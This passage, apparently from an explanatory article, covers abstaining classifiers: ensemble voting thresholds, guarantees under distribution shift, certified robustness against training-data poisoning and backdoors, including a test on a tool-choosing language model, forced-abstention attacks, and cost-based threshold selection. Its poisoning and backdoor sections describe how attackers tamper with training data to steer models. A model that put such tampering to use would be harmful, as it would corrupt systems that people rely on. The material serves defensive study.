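The first limit counts mistakes as a share of all new cases, including rejected ones. If the learner accepts only 2% of new cases and ε is 1%, half of its predictions could be wrong. The second limit doesn't cover new cases, so the learner may reject them all if they are strange enough.

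Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, trains an ordinary classifier and then searches for another rule that gives nearly the same labels on the training cases but different labels on many new ones. It rejects the new cases on which the two differ and repeats the search until it finds no such rule. Rejectron therefore searches for disagreement, whereas bagging relies on resampling to produce it. A rule that predicts repayment only for incomes between 30,000 and one million euros fits the bank's past borrowers as well as a single boundary does, but it would label the mistyped income differently. Rejectron can find this rule only if the operator includes such rules in the class it searches.

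Noisy labels weaken the guarantee considerably. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove the tightest limit so far. Take the rule in the class with the lowest combined error on old and new data, and let λ_train and λ_test be its two error rates. Let m be the lowest training error of any rule in the class. The share of new cases that the system accepts and gets wrong is then at most

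λ_test + (λ_train + m)/η + ε.

If all three error rates are 1% and the system may reject 10% of ordinary cases, the limit is 21% plus ε. If it may reject 20%, the limit falls to 11% plus ε. With error rates of 30%, as on COMPAS, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues gave simple examples in which either the error rate or the rejection rate must be at least on the order of √λ_train, which is 10% when λ_train is 1%.

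Among the cases to which the classifier gives the same label, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' algorithm looks for a region that contains a much larger share of the new cases than of the training cases. It abstains on that region and searches again. If incomes above one million make up 5% of new applications but only 0.01% of past ones, abstaining on them affects very few ordinary applicants. The efficiency results assume that the training inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve, which a bank's records may not follow. Without such assumptions, the problem is probably intractable even for some very simple classes of rules.

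*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) also extends the framework to new cases that an adversary picks one by one, as long as some rule in the class labels everything correctly. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the framework to systems that imitate an expert's sequence of actions and may hand control back to the expert when the environment changes.

### Inputs altered to deceive

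Someone may alter an input so that the system mislabels it, for example by rewording a fraudulent message to get past a filter. The members of a bagged ensemble share much of their training data and rely on many of the same patterns, so an alteration that misleads one member will often mislead the others. If the members are logistic regressions with similar weights, a change in the features that raises one member's score also raises nearly all the others, and the vote may go from unanimously right to unanimously wrong.

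Abstention on close votes catches an altered input only if the alteration leaves it near the members' boundaries.

### How many votes a poisoned example can change

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples to change a model's predictions. It is a risk wherever outsiders contribute to the data, as with spam reports or text collected from the web.

Ordinary bagging offers no guarantee against even one inserted example. The example is in about 63% of the bootstrap samples, or 64 of 101. If it changed the vote of every member that trained on it, a unanimous vote for label 0 would become a majority of 64 to 37 for label 1. One example would hardly change a model trained with a stable procedure such as logistic regression, but a guarantee that holds for every training procedure has to cover the case where all 64 votes change.

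Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, obtained a guarantee by making the samples much smaller. Let each member train on k random draws from n examples, and let g be the gap between the vote shares of the two leading labels among all possible members. The predicted label survives r insertions if

(1 + r/n)^k < 1 + g.

In ordinary bagging k equals n, so a single insertion makes the left side about 2.7. The right side is at most 2, so even a unanimous vote fails the test. With n = 60,000 and k = 100, a unanimous vote passes with up to 417 insertions, and a vote of 80% to 20% passes with up to 282. Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on this limit without assumptions about the training procedure.

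In practice, the operator has to estimate g from a finite number of members. Jia and colleagues' algorithm abstains if it cannot establish which label leads, much like Black and colleagues' binomial test. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 networks to classify images of handwritten digits, each on 100 draws from the training set. For 91.1% of the test images, the prediction was both correct and provably stable against 100 inserted, deleted or modified training examples.

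### Separate parts, one vote each

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, went further and gave the members no training examples in common. A fixed formula uses each example's content to assign it to one of several parts, and one member trains on each part. Inserting or deleting an example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Modifying an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so it can change at most two.

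The guarantee for a prediction, called its certificate, is half the lead in votes, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the calculation uses the lead minus one. With 101 parts and a vote of 87 to 14, the lead is 73 and the certificate is 36. If 36 members switch their votes to the runner-up, the vote becomes 51 to 50 and the label stays the same, but a 37th switch would change the label. A vote of 61 to 40 has a certificate of 10, and one of 51 to 50 has a certificate of zero.

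With κ = 0.75, a system of 101 parts releases a prediction only if at least 87 members agree, so every released label has a certificate of at least 36. The abstention threshold therefore also sets a minimum level of protection against poisoning. However, the certificate covers only the label's stability, so a certified label can still be wrong.

The drawback is that each member trains on so little data. Levine and Feizi obtained the following results on a set of 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly labelled and certified.

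| Parts | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

The largest possible certificate is half the number of parts, but adding parts here made the members too inaccurate to agree. Handwritten digits are easier to learn. With 3,000 parts of about 20 images each, the vote was right on 93% of test images and the median certificate was 509.

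If an attacker can change labels but not images, each member can learn general visual features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. With this method, an ensemble trained on the photographs could use 1,000 parts and reach 89% accuracy, with a median certificate of 392 label changes.

Splitting a small data set leaves each ensemble member with few training examples. If German Credit were split into 101 parts, for example, each would get about seven. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, had the same problem when predicting the topics of scientific papers in a linked network. Splitting the labels into 80 parts reduced accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. They recovered much of the loss by letting each member generate more labels from those in its own part. One poisoned label still affects only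 one vote, because the members share no labels.

### Where certificates stand in 2026

Provable protection against poisoning still usually relies on votes, but researchers have recently questioned whether the data must be split into so many parts. The standard certificate assumes that one changed label can flip a member's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many changed labels each member can withstand.

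If 11 members vote 9 to 2, four of the nine must switch to reverse the result, so the standard certificate covers three label changes. If the four members that are easiest to flip need 5, 8, 12 and 20 changes, an attacker needs 45 in total, and the certificate rises to 44.

On the photographs, this method gave a median certificate of 219 label changes with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. In several experiments, one model trained on all the data had much better certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model trained on separate parts. The results cover only changed labels, and the exact calculations are for idealised, infinitely wide networks, which real networks approximate. Still, the results are good evidence that dividing the data can waste robustness the members would otherwise have.

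*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that, in general, no method can do much better than training members on separate parts of the data. According to the conjecture, if accurate prediction takes at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If 100 examples are enough, a set of 50,000 can tolerate on the order of 500 poisoned ones. Dividing that set into 500 parts can certify predictions against up to 250, which is within a constant factor of that number. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, and the comparison assumes that the members learn from as few examples as possible.

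*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) used these numbers for a language model that chooses which software tool to call. They trained 500 versions of a small model on 100 examples each. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training, and the median certificate was 249. Running all 500 versions one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but need far more hardware.

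Longer texts are harder to certify because a change to one word affects all the words after it. For one model, with 20 parts and nine poisoned examples, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee the first word or word fragment of a reply for 46% of prompts. A run-off, which Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Run-Off Election*, raised this to 62%. In a run-off, every member chooses between the two labels that got the most votes in the first round, so members that first voted for other labels still affect the result. A run-off makes no difference when there are only two labels.

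Ghitu and Wicker also tested an actual attack that tampered with 10% of the training data to make models bring up a chosen company or topic. Ensembles of 20 models reduced its success rate in all 24 comparisons, in one case from 49% to 6%. Their certificates cover at most about 10 changed examples, so this protection goes well beyond what they could prove, and a different attack might overcome it.

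Attackers can also poison the training data and then alter the input they want mislabelled. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify predictions against both at once. Their system combines bagging with random noise added to the training examples and the input. The certificate depends on how many training examples the attacker can change, by how much, and how far the attacker can alter the input.

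### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker who cannot reverse a prediction may still be able to make the system withhold it. The following table shows how many votes would have to change in an ensemble of 101 separate parts with κ = 0.75.

| Original vote | To cause an abstention | To reverse the majority | To release the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 0 | 15 | 51 | 87 |
| 95 to 6 | 9 | 45 | 81 |
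| 87 to 14 | 1 | 37 | 73 |

A higher threshold makes it harder for an attacker to force a wrong label but easier to force an abstention. In a case with an 87 to 14 vote, the threshold raises the number of votes an attacker must change to get a wrong label released from 37 to 73, but changing a single vote is enough to send the case to a reviewer.

Because the same poisoned members vote on every case, 15 poisoned examples could at worst make the system abstain on everything, including cases that had unanimous votes. Real examples would rarely have such a uniform effect. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) calculates how many predictions a single set of poisoned examples can change at once, which is often fewer than the separate certificates suggest. An operator worried about mass abstention would need a similar calculation of how many cases could be pushed below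 the voting threshold at once.

Unfamiliar or altered inputs can also fill the reviewers' queue without poisoning. PQ learning does not prevent this, because it limits rejections only for ordinary cases. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases a day and its reviewers can handle 250. At an abstention rate of 20% they keep up, but at 40% the backlog grows by 150 cases a day. Reviewers who hurry will make more mistakes, and an operator who lowers the threshold to clear the backlog releases the predictions that most needed review. Tracking the abstention rate for each source of cases would help show where a sudden increase comes from, and reserving some review time for each source would keep any one source from taking up all the reviewers' time.

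### Feigned uncertainty

Operators can also misuse abstention. A lender barred from openly refusing people from a certain district could claim its model is uncertain about them and send them all to a slow review. Rabanser shows that an operator can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping the model's accuracy high. An audit of accuracy would therefore miss the manipulation.

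The proposed check compares the reported confidence with how often the predictions are right. Suppose the lender's model reports 60% confidence for 200 applicants from the district, and the system abstains below 70%. If the uncertainty is genuine, about 120 of the predicted labels should be correct. If 190 are correct, the reported confidence is much too low. The abstained-set error is then 5%, so the 200 abstentions prevent only 10 mistakes.

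The auditor needs a reference set with known outcomes that includes enough people from the affected group. If the 60% were accurate, all five labels would still be correct about 8% of the time in a set with only five applicants from the district. With 20 applicants, 19 or more labels would be correct in only about one in 2,000 audits.

An operator might also show the auditor a model it hasn't manipulated but use another one for customers. Rabanser therefore combines the calibration audit with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The operator can prove that the reported confidence came from a particular model while keeping the model secret. For a bagged ensemble, such a proof would have to cover the votes of all its members.

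Bagged ensembles also make the audit harder because their vote shares can be badly calibrated even when nobody has acted dishonestly, as in Breiman's example. A gap between agreement and accuracy is therefore more suspicious if it appears in one group but not in similar cases outside it.

*Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) offers a benchmark for how much abstention a group requires. Its method produces a classifier that abstains in each group no more often than the best abstaining classifier from a chosen class, within a small margin, even when groups overlap. If this method abstains on 10% of applicants from the district and the lender's system abstains on 40%, the lender should have to explain the difference, which may be due to a poor model rather than dishonesty.

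The benchmark allows more abstention when outcomes are noisy. Each classifier in the comparison combines two rules, one that never wrongly predicts 1 and one that never wrongly predicts 0, and abstains when they disagree. On data like COMPAS, where people with similar records have different outcomes, the first rule would have to predict 0 for almost everyone and the second would have to predict 1. The best such classifier would abstain on nearly every defendant, so an operator could abstain almost as often without exceeding the benchmark.

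## Choosing the threshold

Cooper and colleagues use κ = 0.75 as an example and write that the right value depends on the task. They say the same about the choice between simple and super ensembling, since some applications cannot tolerate many abstentions. The right threshold depends on how serious mistakes are, how expensive reviews are, how often reviewers are wrong, how many cases they can handle, and how well the votes separate right predictions from wrong ones.

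### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's rule, the standard answer since 1970, puts a price on both options. Let c be the cost of a wrong decision, d the cost of abstaining, and e the probability that the predicted label is wrong for a particular case. Predicting then costs e·c on average, and abstaining costs d. The total cost is a sum over cases, so the operator minimises it by taking the cheaper option each time. That means abstaining when

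e > d/c.

If an abstained case goes to a reviewer who may also be wrong, d has two parts. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, add the price of the review to the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. If a review costs r and the reviewer is wrong on a share h of deferred cases, d = r + h·c, and the operator should defer when

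e > r/c + h.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Cost of a review | Reviewer's error rate | Cost of deferring | Defer if e is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0% | 50 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10% | 150 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30% | 350 | 35% |
| 100 | 50 | 10% | 60 | 60% |

In the last row, deferring is never worthwhile. With two labels, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so no case reaches the 60% chance of error needed to justify deferring. Even with a reviewer who never made mistakes, deferring would be only as good as predicting when the two labels were equally likely, and worse otherwise.

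The rule has to hold for each kind of case, because deferral can save money on average and still lose money on some cases. The hypothetical ensemble from the first section abstained on 200 cases and would have been wrong on 35% of them. If a wrong decision costs 1,000 and reviewers are wrong on 20% of these cases, deferring the whole set saves money if a review costs less than 1,000 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 150. But suppose the ensemble's error rate is 45% on 120 of the cases and 20% on the other 80. At 50 per review, deferring one of the 80 costs 50 + 1,000 × 0.20 = 250 and predicting it costs 200, so the operator should lower the threshold and let the ensemble predict them. Singh and colleagues calculate their break-even review price from such an average, so a review price below it does not show that the threshold is right.

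The same prices can settle the choice of ensembling method. Per 1,000 people in the COMPAS data, simple ensembling with random forests abstained on about 430 more people than super ensembling and made about 170 fewer mistakes. If a mistake costs 1,000, simple ensembling is cheaper when deferring a case costs less than 170,000/430, or about 395. If each review costs 50, simple ensembling is cheaper only if reviewers are wrong on less than about 35% of the additional cases. People's error rates on COMPAS defendants have been close to that, so either method could be cheaper.

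### Three ways to state the goal

Many operators cannot say what a mistake costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, for which meaningful costs are hard to find. The operator can then state the goal in another way. There are three common versions:

- Least total cost, which is Chow's goal.
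- Least selective error at a fixed reviewer capacity, for example when staff can review 200 of every 1,000 cases.
- Most coverage under an error ceiling, for example when at most 5% of the released predictions may be wrong.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three goals lead to the same family of rules. The system ranks cases by their expected error, predicts those below a limit and defers those above it. Only the limit depends on the goal. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) similarly shows that when abstentions are capped, the best rule coincides with Chow's rule for some penalty on abstaining. A capacity limit therefore implies such a penalty. If a hospital has no room to review cases with an error probability of 18%, it is acting as if deferring a case were at least 18% as bad as a mistake.

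The equivalence holds only if the score ranks cases correctly by expected error, which votes do only roughly, and if deferring carries the same expected loss for every case. When a reviewer is much better at some cases than at others, as the loan officer was with recent arrivals, the rule with the lowest expected loss ranks cases by the difference between the ensemble's error and the reviewer's.

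Ties need separate treatment because votes are whole numbers. Suppose staff can review 200 of 1,000 cases. Requiring 87 votes defers 190 cases, and requiring 88 defers 215, because 25 cases have exactly 87. The optimal rule of Franc and colleagues defers 10 of these 25 at random to reach 200. A patient might reasonably object if chance determined whether a doctor looked at their scan. The operator can avoid this by breaking ties with the members' averaged probabilities.

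An error ceiling limits only the average error rate, so it can let through individual predictions that are likely to be wrong. If a system releases 600 cases with an error rate of 2% and 150 with an error rate of 17%, its selective error is 5%. Chow's rule with d/c = 5% would defer all 150 of the higher-error cases.

Waiting times grow steeply as reviewers approach full workload, so a single number doesn't fully describe their capacity. Singh and colleagues model the reviewers as a queue with random arrivals. In the simplest such model, one reviewer completes 60 cases a day on average. If 50 cases arrive per day, the average case takes a tenth of a working day from arrival to decision. At 57 it takes a third of a day, and at 59 a full day. Setting the threshold to use all available capacity therefore creates a long queue.

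### When one kind of mistake is worse

Suppose that missing a reoffender costs 3,000, a false alarm costs 1,000, a review costs 50 and reviewers are wrong on 10% of both groups. For a defendant who will reoffend with probability p, the expected costs are:

- 3,000·p for predicting 0,
- 1,000·(1 − p) for predicting 1,
- 50 + 0.1 × (3,000·p + 1,000·(1 − p)) = 150 + 200·p for deferring.

Predicting 0 is cheapest when p is below 5.4%, and predicting 1 is cheapest when p is above 70.8%. The system should defer everyone in between. If both mistakes cost 1,000, the limits would be 15% and 85%.

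A single κ cannot express two such limits, because it requires the same number of votes for either label. When the two mistakes have unequal costs, each label needs its own vote requirement, here a strict one for releasing a 0 and a looser one for releasing a 1. If the operator has a cap on abstentions but no cost for them, the relative costs of the two mistakes are enough to set both requirements. *MOBA* (2019) attributes this version to Pietraszek.

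Operators who cannot quantify the harm of each kind of mistake can set a separate error limit for each class. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (September 2026), Kalan, Deng and Hamidi look for the rule that abstains least while respecting both limits. They train two classifiers together, one that marks cases that could belong to class 0 and one that marks cases that could belong to class 1. The system abstains when both classifiers mark a case.

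With both error limits set at 5%, the best version abstained on 43% of simulated telescope recordings, compared with 60% for an older method that first estimates probabilities and then sets thresholds. On spinal measurements from 310 patients, the abstention rates were 26% and 35%, respectively. The limits held only approximately, since the average error for one class of patients was 5.4%.

Kalan and colleagues measure each class's error as a share of all its cases, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose there are 400 reoffenders, and the system abstains on 300, labels 80 correctly and gets 20 wrong. The error is then 20/400 = 5%, but among the reoffenders the system labels, it is 20/100 = 20%. Rava and Gang (2026) limit this second rate, the selective error within each class, in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*.

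In their COMPAS experiment, tightening such limits sharply increased abstention. They used a single logistic regression with three features and chose its two thresholds on 4,000 labelled cases so that both limits would hold with 95% probability. When at most 30% of the predictions in each class could be wrong, the system abstained on 35.5% of defendants. At 25% the abstention rate was 64.0%, and at 20% it was 95.8%. Someone who picks a round number as an error limit may not realise that lowering it by five points can send nearly another third of all cases to reviewers.

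### Turning κ into an error rate

All of these rules need the probability that a prediction is wrong, which κ does not provide. The threshold sets how much the members must agree, but how often they are wrong when they agree that much depends on the data. At κ = 0.75, random forests had a selective error of 23–24% on COMPAS and about 8% on Old Adult.

The operator can find the error rates by running the ensemble on cases with known outcomes that were not used in training. The table below shows invented results for 101 members voting on whether each of 1,000 scans shows a condition that needs treatment.

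| Votes for the leading label | Scans | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–55 | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 56–73 | 110 | 44 | 40% |
| 74–86 | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 87–95 | 150 | 27 | 18% |
| 96–100 | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| 101 | 350 | 7 | 2% |

Applying Chow's rule requires these error rates for each group of votes. At κ = 0.75, the ensemble releases the last three groups with a selective error of 54/750, or 7.2%, but it is wrong on 18% of the scans with 87 to 95 votes. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of deferred cases, a mistake costs 1,000 and a review costs 50, the highest acceptable error rate for release is 15%. The scans with 87 to 95 votes should therefore go to a reviewer, even though the selective error is far below 15%.

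If labelled cases are scarce, the operator can build the same table from out-of-bag votes. In an ensemble of 101, each training example gets only about 37 such votes, and κ = 0.75 requires 32 of them to agree. With fewer votes, the vote share is noisier and more cases land in the wrong row. If 85.4% of all possible models agree on a case, the standard deviation of its vote share is 5.8 percentage points with 37 votes and 3.5 with 101. Training about 275 members gives each example roughly 101 out-of-bag votes.

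### How far to trust a measured error rate

An error rate measured on a few dozen cases can be low by luck. Suppose an ensemble predicts 59 validation cases (labelled cases set aside for checking it) and gets them all right. If its true selective error were b, the probability of this would be (1 − b)^59, which equals 0.05 when b = 4.95%. An ensemble with a higher selective error would get all 59 right less than 5% of the time, so 4.95% is called the 95% upper limit.

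With k mistakes in m predicted cases, the upper limit is the b that solves

Σ C(m, j)·b^j·(1 − b)^(m−j) = δ,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k, C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m, and δ is 0.05 for a 95% limit. One mistake in 59 raises the limit to 7.8%. An operator who wants a limit of 5% despite one mistake needs 93 predicted cases.

Only predicted cases count towards m, so an ensemble that abstains on 65% of cases needs about 169 labelled cases to get 59 predictions. Published guarantees also differ in the quantity they limit. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) limits wrong predictions as a share of all cases, including abstentions. At an abstention rate of 65%, a 5% limit on this share would allow a selective error of 14%.

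The formula also assumes independent cases. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), a language model answered each problem almost five times on average, and its answers to the same problem tended to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.45. A hundred such answers contain much less information than answers to a hundred different problems. Several scans of one patient are dependent in the same way. Out-of-bag results are also dependent, because each example helped train members that vote on the others, so the limit does not strictly apply to them.

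### The correction for trying several thresholds

An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps one that passes is more likely to keep an unsafe one that passed by luck. If 20 unsafe thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Results from thresholds tested on the same cases are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but it can be well above 5%.

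Rava and Gang simulated an earlier method that sets thresholds so that the observed errors just meet the limits, with no safety margin. The true error exceeded at least one of the two limits in 36% to 77% of runs, depending on the setting.

Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced a correction for deep networks. Their algorithm sorts m validation cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the upper limit on the error is below the target, it tries a more lenient threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Halving the range each time takes about log₂ m steps, or 13 for 5,000 cases, so they divide δ by 13. The thresholds the search reaches depend on the labels, but counting only 13 is still safe if the true selective error never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Without that assumption, the operator should count every threshold the search could have reached.

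One test of the method used a network that classified small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals and, without abstaining, was wrong on about 6.5% of them. With δ = 0.001 and a target error rate of 5%, the network classified 96% of the test images and was wrong on 4.9% of those. With a target of 1%, it classified 79% and was wrong on 0.9%.

The general form of this correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. For 20 thresholds, δ falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the number of error-free predictions needed for a limit of 5% rises from 59 to 117. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied the correction to 315 combinations of scores, thresholds and sample sizes, again with a network that classified the small photographs. With 1,000 validation images and a 5% target, the best score released 85% of the test images, with an observed error of 2%. The error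 was below the target because being confident of meeting it with so few labels requires a margin. With 250 images, two of the five scores could not meet the target at any threshold.

The operator can avoid a Bonferroni correction by picking a threshold on one labelled sample and testing only that threshold on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) offers this alternative. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes another method, which uses a single sample. The operator fixes an order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. This procedure can release an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

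For the invented scans, the strictest threshold (κ = 1) made 7 mistakes in 350 predictions, which gives an upper limit of 3.7% on the error rate. At κ = 0.90 there were 27 mistakes in 600, an observed error of 4.5% with an upper limit of 6.2%. An operator with a 5% ceiling therefore has to use κ = 1 and abstain on 65% of scans. A Bonferroni correction for five thresholds raises the limits to 4.5% and 6.9%, which leaves the choice unchanged. Even if the operator tested only κ = 0.90, certifying it at an observed error of 4.5% would take a little over 5,000 predicted scans.

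When thresholds are tested in a fixed order, a strict one may fail because it leaves few predictions to test. Rava and Gang avoid both the fixed order and the division of δ by bounding the chance that any unsafe pair of thresholds passes. On COMPAS with limits of 25%, their method had an abstention rate of 64.0%, compared with 74.2% for a refinement of Bonferroni and 79.0% for fixed-order testing. Fixed-order testing abstained on every case in 342 of 1,000 random splits of the data, while their method did so in one.

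Other recent methods extend the guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) covers errors that do not fall steadily as the threshold rises, using a measure of how much the chosen threshold depends on any single validation case. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify the selective error, the share of cases released and the system's usefulness together. All of these methods give guarantees that hold on average over future predicted cases from the same source. The guarantees do not ensure the same error rate for every group of patients or cover the reviewers' mistakes.

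### Two institutions with the same ensemble

A city hospital and a rural clinic both use the invented ensemble on similar patients. At both, a wrong decision costs 1,000 and a review costs 50. The hospital's specialists are wrong on 10% of deferred scans and the clinic's general practitioners on 30%, regardless of which scans are deferred. Deferring a scan therefore costs an average of 150 at the hospital and 350 at the clinic. The last two columns show the total cost per 1,000 scans.

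| κ | Abstention rate | Selective error | City hospital | Rural clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0% | 14.1% | 141,000 | 141,000 |
| 0.50 | 4% | 12.8% | 129,000 | 137,000 |
| 0.60 | 15% | 9.3% | 101,500 | **131,500** |
| 0.75 | 25% | 7.2% | 91,500 | 141,500 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 4.5% | **87,000** | 167,000 |
| 1.00 | 65% | 2.0% | 104,500 | 234,500 |

The hospital should choose κ = 0.90 and the clinic κ = 0.60. At κ = 0.75, the clinic would do slightly worse than if it never abstained. A scan with 80 votes has a 25% chance of a wrong label, so a specialist will probably improve on the ensemble, but a general practitioner probably won't.

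The exact thresholds are less certain than the difference between the institutions. The hospital prefers 0.90 to 0.75 because the ensemble was wrong on 27 of the 150 scans with 87 to 95 votes, and 23 errors would have been enough to justify that preference. Another sample of the same size could easily contain only 22. But the ensemble was wrong on 25 of the 100 scans with 74 to 86 votes, well above the hospital's break-even point of 15 and well below the clinic's 35. The hospital should therefore defer these scans and the clinic should release them, even if the sampling error is fairly large.

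If the hospital's specialists can review only 250 of every 1,000 scans, it has to settle for κ = 0.75. Each further review would save 180 − 150 = 30, so hiring more specialists is worthwhile only if it adds less than 30 to the price of a review. Workload may matter even without a limit on reviews, since Singh and colleagues warn that tired reviewers make more mistakes. If the specialists' error rate rose from 10% to 15% when they read 400 scans instead of 250, κ = 0.90 would cost 107,000, and κ = 0.75 would be better.

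Suppose a regulator requires an observed selective error of at most 5%. Both institutions would have to use at least κ = 0.90. At κ = 0.90, the clinic's ensemble would make 27 mistakes and the general practitioners 120. The clinic would meet the standard, but its patients would be treated slightly worse, with 147 mistakes in total compared with 141 if the clinic never abstained.

### When to set the threshold again

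New kinds of cases can change the error rate at every vote count. Even a change in how common each label is can change the overall selective error. Suppose the selective error is 20% for patients who need treatment and 5% for those who don't. If 30% of the patients who get a prediction need treatment, the overall selective error is 9.5%. If that share rises to 50%, the error rises to 12.5%, although the ensemble is no worse at recognising either group. Rava and Gang's class-specific limits still hold after such a change, provided that the kinds of patients within each class stay the same.

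The operator also needs a new table after retraining the members, because the same κ can then give different abstention and error rates. More training data makes members agree more, even on unpredictable cases such as the salaried tenants. An operator who retrains on a larger data set and keeps the old threshold may see fewer abstentions and conclude that the ensemble has improved. Checking every new version against the same validation cases also counts as trying more thresholds, so the operator has to correct for the repeated checks or label new cases.

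Outcomes for released cases are the natural source of such labels. Singh and colleagues recommend recording them along with the reviewers' decisions. If outcomes take years to appear, the operator can instead send a random sample of released cases to the best available reviewers, though the reviewers' mistakes limit the precision of the check.

A change in review capacity, price or accuracy affects the costs but not the ensemble's error rates, so the operator can reuse the table. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee covers every threshold that passed the test, so the operator can switch among these without new labels. But if the hospital tested only κ = 0.90 and then loses two specialists, it needs fresh validation cases before it can certify a lower threshold.
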